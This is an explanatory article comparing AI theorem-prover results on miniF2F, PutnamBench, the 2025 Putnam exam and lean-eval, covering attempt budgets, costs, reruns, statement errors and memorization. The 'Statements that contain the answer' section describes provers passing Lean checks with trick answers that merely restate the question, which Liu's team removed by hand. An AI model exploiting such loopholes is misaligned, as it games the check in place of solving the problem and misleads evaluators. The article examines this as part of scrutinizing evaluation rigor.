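|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GPT-f | Lean 3 | 1 search | 24.6% |
| 2022 | DSP, human drafts | Isabelle | 100 sketches | 39.3% |
| 2024 | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | Lean 4 | 32 | 50.0% |
| 2025 | STP | Lean 4 | 3,200 | 65.0% |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671B | Lean 4 | 8,192 | 88.9% |
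| 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | Lean 4 | 8,192 | 92.2% |
| 2025 | Delta Prover | Lean 4 | up to 16,384 model calls | 95.9% |
| 2025 | Hilbert | Lean 4 | up to about 11,300 model calls | 99.2% |
| 2025 | Seed-Prover | Lean 4 | repairs and lemmas, no fixed number | 99.6% |

Seed-Prover has the highest score here, with one problem unsolved. Each problem is worth 0.4 points, so the top two systems differ by one problem.

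"Lean 4" in the table covers several editions of miniF2F with different corrections. The DSP+ team found eight faulty statements in one edition, which probably limits scores on it to 96.7%. Hilbert and Seed-Prover both scored higher, so they presumably used an edition with at least some of those errors fixed. In *Discover and Prove*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) rechecked miniF2F and repaired about 15 errors.

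### PutnamBench

All of these results are in Lean 4. The totals differ because the maintainers kept adding problems.

| Date | System | Solved | Share | Budget per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul 2024 | All provers in the first tests | 1 of 640 | 0.2% | varied |
| Early 2025 | STP | 8 of 644 | 1.2% | 3,200 attempts |
| Apr 2025 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671B | 47 of 657 | 7.2% | 1,024 attempts |
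| Jul 2025 | Seed-Prover, medium | 331 of 657 | 50.4% | 18 days on one H20 GPU |
| Aug 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 86 of 644 | 13.4% | 184 attempts with self-correction |
| Sep 2025 | Hilbert | 462 of 660 | 70.0% | about 1,840 attempts on average |
| Dec 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | 580 of 660 | 87.9% | 10 days on one H20 GPU |
| Dec 2025 | Aleph, two runs | 637 of 672 | 94.8% | $54 per solved problem |
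| Jan 2026 | Aleph, three runs | 668 of 672 | 99.4% | $68 per solved problem |
| Aug 2026 | Aleph, four runs | 672 of 672 | 100% | $74 per solved problem |
| Oct 2026 | EasyProver | 669 of 672 | 99.6% | over 300 helper agents for the hardest proofs |

The same result can appear with different numbers. In March 2025 Tsoukalas and colleagues listed STP's 8 solved problems as 8 of 657, with 4,096 attempts.

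The company Logical Intelligence built Aleph to prove that software is correct and then tried it on mathematics. *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that successful proofs took about six hours and ran to 924 lines of Lean on average, and that they cost between 9 cents and $1,468.74 each.

Aleph had the English text of each problem as well as the Lean statement, and it also proposed corrections to 28 problems, 4.2% of the total, where the two didn't match. People at the company checked the corrections, and the maintainers of PutnamBench accepted all of them. Some of the earlier systems' failures may therefore have been on statements that were impossible to prove.

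### What extra attempts buy

STP's results on miniF2F show how a score depends on the number of attempts. The model is the same in every row.

| Attempts per problem | Score | Problems solved (of 244) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 61.2% | about 149 |
| 3,200 | 65.0% | about 159 |
| 25,600 | 67.6% | about 165 |

Raising the number of attempts per problem from 128 to 3,200 solved about ten more problems, and raising it again to 25,600 solved about six more. If the program stops working on a problem once it has a proof, the first increase means up to 3,072 more attempts at each of 95 unsolved problems, or about 30,000 attempts for each extra problem solved. The second increase takes about 300,000 attempts for each extra problem solved.

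Each doubling of the attempts added between 0.8 and 0.9 points in both steps. One would expect a steady gain per doubling if the problems vary enormously in difficulty. With a hundred attempts, the model solves most problems where it succeeds once in ten tries. With a thousand, it also solves most of those where it succeeds once in a hundred, and so on. If each of these groups is about the same size, every tenfold increase in attempts adds about the same number of solved problems.

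Jason Rute reported a similar pattern in the discussion after the announcement by Tsoukalas and colleagues, and wondered why so few papers plot the whole curve when doing so takes no new experiments. The mathematician Will Sawin pointed out that the pattern can't last, since no prover can solve more than 100% of the problems. Sawin also warned against ranking provers by how steeply their curves rise, because two curves can cross, as He's team found for a model before and after training with GRPO.

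Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solves 88.1% of miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem. STP would need about 300 billion attempts per problem to match that rate if it kept gaining 0.87 percentage points each time the number of attempts doubled. The extrapolation isn't realistic, but it shows roughly how little extra attempts achieve compared with a better model.

### Equal attempts, equal tokens or equal money

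An attempt can be a few lines of Lean or many pages of reasoning. During training, STP's outputs averaged about 210 tokens, and assuming that its test proofs were about as long, it compares with DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on miniF2F as follows:

| | STP | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 671 billion |
| Attempts per problem | 3,200 | 32 |
| Tokens per attempt | about 210 | 6,752 |
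| Tokens per problem | about 670,000 | about 216,000 |
| Score | 65.0% | 82.4% |

DeepSeek's model used a hundredth of the attempts but about a third of the tokens. Each of its tokens also takes more compute to generate, though not a hundred times more, because the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. It is clearly the better prover, but whether it was also cheaper to run depends on the hardware and can't be determined from the published scores.

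Attempts are even harder to count when a model can repair a failed proof. For general-purpose models, *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (Klingner, Bladek and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports pass@k for independent attempts and refine@k for repeated revision. For agents, the number of attempts is almost meaningless. According to Aleph's pages, each run launched each problem once, but a solved problem took 2,538 Lean checks on average and 37,061 at most.

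Money is the most practical common unit, although prices change quickly. In March 2025 Tsoukalas and colleagues gave four general-purpose models one attempt at each of the 657 PutnamBench problems, and all four scored zero. The whole test cost about $20 for OpenAI's o3-mini, about $21 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, $3 for DeepSeek-R1 and almost nothing for Gemini 2.0.

That is at most about 3 cents per problem, and Aleph's average is over 2,000 times as much. So the difference between 0% in 2025 and 100% in 2026 comes partly from better models and partly from a far larger budget. Many of the 2025 proofs looked plausible but failed on details such as Lean 3 syntax. Tsoukalas expected that an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, able to revise its proofs, could have taken first place on the leaderboard, which at the time required solving more than 8 problems.

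### One run or the union of several

Aleph's 672 solutions come from four runs. In the first, it solved 500 problems with a limit of $100 per problem. Logical Intelligence then reran it on the unsolved problems with a limit of $300, then $1,000, and finally another $500 for the last few. The average costs below are calculated from the totals that Logical Intelligence published in January 2026 and the final totals from August.

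| Runs | New problems solved | Average cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 637 | $54 |
| Third | 31 | $349 |
| Fourth | 4 | about $1,084 |

The last four problems cost about 20 times as much each as the first 637. A system that had one run at $100 per problem should be compared with Aleph's result of 500 of 672, or 74%. According to the January page, Aleph solved 668 problems "on a single attempt per problem", but this is true only within each run.

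There is nothing wrong with rerunning failures, since Lean checks the proofs either way. But a rival should get the same treatment.

The reported costs include failed runs, but for the 28 problems whose statements were corrected, they leave out everything spent before the correction. If each of these problems had used up the first two limits by then, including that spending would add $400 for each and raise the overall average from $74 to about $91. The omission has little effect on the overall average but a larger one on the third run, where 12 of the 31 problems had corrected statements.

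### Statements that contain the answer

Lean users say a problem is in *Easy Mode* when its formal statement already contains the answer, and in *Hard Mode* when the system must also find the answer. By Liu and colleagues' count, 340 of the 660 problems then in PutnamBench ask for an answer. Tsoukalas's team ran the first PutnamBench tests in Easy Mode, with the correct answers already filled in.

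Hard Mode needs a rule about what counts as an answer. Suppose the problem is to find all real numbers x with x² = 4. Lean accepts this:

```
def solution : Set ℝ := {x | x ^ 2 = 4}

theorem find_x : {x : ℝ | x ^ 2 = 4} = solution := by
  rfl
```

The "answer" just repeats the question, so `rfl`, which proves that a thing equals itself, is enough to prove it. The expected answer is {−2, 2}, but Lean has no criterion for whether an answer is simple enough. In the PutnamBench discussion, Adam Topaz illustrated this with a few lines of Lean that "decide" the Riemann hypothesis by giving the hypothesis itself as the answer. One can require the literal value `True` or `False` for yes-or-no questions, but Tsoukalas had no general rule for other questions.

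Liu and colleagues avoid this by using two models. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b works out the answer in ordinary language, checks its reasoning up to 30 times, and writes the answer into the Lean statement. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B then makes 32 attempts at the proof. Because the answer slot is already filled, the prover can't put a copy of the question there.

| Benchmark | Solved with the answer supplied | Solved in Hard Mode |
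|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (244 problems) | 215 | 201 |
| PutnamBench (660 problems) | 43 | 36 |

The Hard Mode counts include the problems that require only a proof. The loss is fairly small in both cases. Without the self-checking step, the miniF2F count was 204. Finding answers was not the main difficulty. On Putnam, gpt-oss-120b got 293 of the 340 answers right (86%), but the prover completed only 19 of those proofs. On miniF2F, gpt-oss-120b got every answer right.

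So Easy Mode inflated the scores of provers of that strength only a little. The inflation would be larger for a stronger prover. One that could prove every true statement would still solve only 86% of these Putnam problems if it relied on the same model for the answers.

Splitting the work between two models mattered a great deal, though. When Liu and colleagues gave the prover the miniF2F statements with both gaps open, it solved only 57, excluding trick solutions they removed by hand. They attributed this to a lack of training on such tasks.

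Including the answer in the formal statement can also weaken the theorem. One miniF2F problem, from the 1962 International Mathematical Olympiad, is to find all real numbers that satisfy an inequality. The usual Lean version states only that every solution lies in certain ranges, not that every number in those ranges is a solution. A proof of this half of the problem still counts as a full success.

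### Do the scores reflect memory?

The problems in both benchmarks and their English solutions are public, so a model may have been trained on them. Liu and colleagues call this the main limitation of their results, because the developers of both models released the weights but not the training data.

A model that remembers a solution in English is still far from having a 924-line Lean proof. Tsoukalas's team deliberately left formal proofs out of PutnamBench, so a model that knows a solution mainly has a good draft, and good drafts made little difference to the results of DSP+ or Patel's coding agents. Leaving out the proofs protects less against memorization as more teams publish their own.

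The cleanest test uses problems that didn't exist when the model was trained. The Putnam competition of December 6, 2025 provided twelve. *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), published by the company Axiom, reports that Axiom's staff received the problems from an official proctor as each half of the exam began and gave them to their system, AxiomProver. It proved all twelve in Lean, eight of them before the exam ended. At least four of the problems asked for an answer, and no published answer was available to include in the formal statement.

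Memorization can't explain this result, but twelve problems are a small sample. A system that solves 78% of such problems on average would get all twelve right about 5% of the time. Axiom's account doesn't give the computing budget, so its cost can't be compared with Aleph's $74.

A success rate on contest problems mixes two kinds of difficulty, finding an argument and writing it out for Lean, and a problem can be hard in one way without being hard in the other. People can sketch a proof of Problem A5, about counting permutations, in a couple of paragraphs, but AxiomProver needed 518 minutes and 2,054 lines for it. Problem A2, a calculus exercise that Axiom counts among the most approachable, was also laborious to formalize. The system took less time, five hours, to solve A6, a divisibility problem that nearly all of the company's own mathematicians had failed to solve.

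Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model, later used Rocq to prove 10 of the 12 problems on the same exam. Liu (2026) announced on January 20, in *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025*, that an agent built on Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 had proved all 12 in Lean.

Joseph Myers asked how the team had chosen the agent's settings. The paper listed a different budget for each problem and a special procedure for A5, in which separate agents worked on parts of the proof. Myers distinguished three cases:

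- The team froze the system before the exam, and it made every later choice by itself.
- People chose the settings after seeing the problems but ran the system only once.
- People adjusted the settings over several runs, in response to what had failed.

Myers thinks only the first would be a genuine AI solution, and the third would be closer to a collaboration between people and AI. Liu replied that the team had calculated the budgets after the proofs were finished, and that the agent had decided by itself to split off part of A5. This answers the specific questions, but it doesn't settle whether the system was frozen before the exam or how many runs there were. By late January the problems had also been public for six weeks, so AxiomProver's eight proofs during the exam are stronger evidence.

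EasyProver's six proofs of problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad are also good evidence that it did not rely on memorized solutions. They are slightly weaker evidence than a live test would be, because Ganguly's team published them about three months after the contest.

### Familiar problems in unfamiliar terms

Another way to test for memorization is to keep the mathematics the same and change how it is written. Leang's team made mild changes of this kind to miniF2F problems, and the provers they tested lost roughly 3 to 5 points. TaoBench goes further by using unfamiliar definitions, and the obfuscated Natural Number Game renames the notation in a beginner's Lean course.

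Here is a small example of a changed definition. It builds the natural numbers from scratch under new names and asks for a proof that addition can be done in either order:

```
inductive N where
  | z : N
  | s : N → N

def N.add : N → N → N
  | a, .z => a
  | a, .s b => .s (N.add a b)

theorem add_swap (a b : N) : N.add a b = N.add b a := by
  sorry
```

For Lean's own natural numbers, the library theorem `Nat.add_comm` proves this in one step, and so does the tactic `omega`. Neither works here, because Lean treats `N` as an unrelated type. The prover has to show by induction that adding `z` on the left changes nothing, and then that `s` can be moved out of the left operand, before it can prove the theorem.

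A model may score lower on a problem with new definitions even if it wasn't relying on memorization, because it loses the library and the automatic tactics as well as the theorem names it remembers. Losing the library and tactics would slow down an expert too. Renaming alone is a fairer test of memory if the tactics still work. Problems with new definitions are closer to research, where mathematicians often work with objects that aren't in Mathlib.

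### Harder benchmarks

PutnamBench can't distinguish between systems that score 100%, so it is now useful mainly for measuring cost and testing small models. Its closest successor is lean-eval, a public leaderboard that the Lean project set up in April 2026. The problems in lean-eval are mostly known theorems with published informal proofs, stated in Lean using Mathlib and at most about a page of extra definitions. At launch, the project hoped they would be "mostly, but not entirely, out of reach" of the public models of the time.

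ByteDance's Seed Prover led an early version of the leaderboard with 45 solved problems. In the Lean project's later standings, Axiom Prover is first with 264, from submissions between August 29 and October 15, 2026, and a team called Humanfia is second with 262. The solved problems range from proving that symplectic matrices have determinant 1 to proving the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture. The organizers can add new problems, so the benchmark may not stay solved.

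The proofs are well checked. Under the Lean project's rules, a submission counts only if a program confirms that it proves the original statement, and if both Lean's kernel and the independent kernel nanoda accept it. The ranking is less reliable, for several reasons.

The scores are cumulative. The Lean project ranks teams by the number of problems they have solved, regardless of cost, and Axiom's total combines submissions from about seven weeks. An entry's label can also be out of date. Humanfia's entry is listed as "Humanifa + GPT 5.6 sol", but the team produced many of its hardest proofs with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

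People also contribute more than on PutnamBench. For the Kakeya conjecture, Humanfia's agents started from a package with notes on the route, the relevant papers and a few Lean lemmas. Submissions may also import existing Lean projects. The team's proof for the Hopf problem, which concerns complex structures on the six-dimensional sphere, imports a project called HopfProblem, so part of the work may already have been done. This help doesn't make the proofs less valid, and mathematicians work the same way, but a result of 264 against 262 doesn't show which model is better.

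The choice of problems put Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, at a disadvantage. The organizer used Aristotle to help prepare the problems and usually dropped any that it could solve with a single query.

Two other benchmarks address weaknesses that lean-eval does not. ProofBench, from Vals AI, has 100 private problems at advanced undergraduate and graduate level. According to Epoch AI, every model gets the same tools and up to 40 turns per problem, which makes the scores more comparable. Keeping the problems private makes memorization less of a concern, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the statements for errors. *Live Lean Triathlon* (Cao, Qiu and colleagues) proposes a benchmark that keeps adding new problems and has three modes, which differ in how much mathematical guidance the prover receives.
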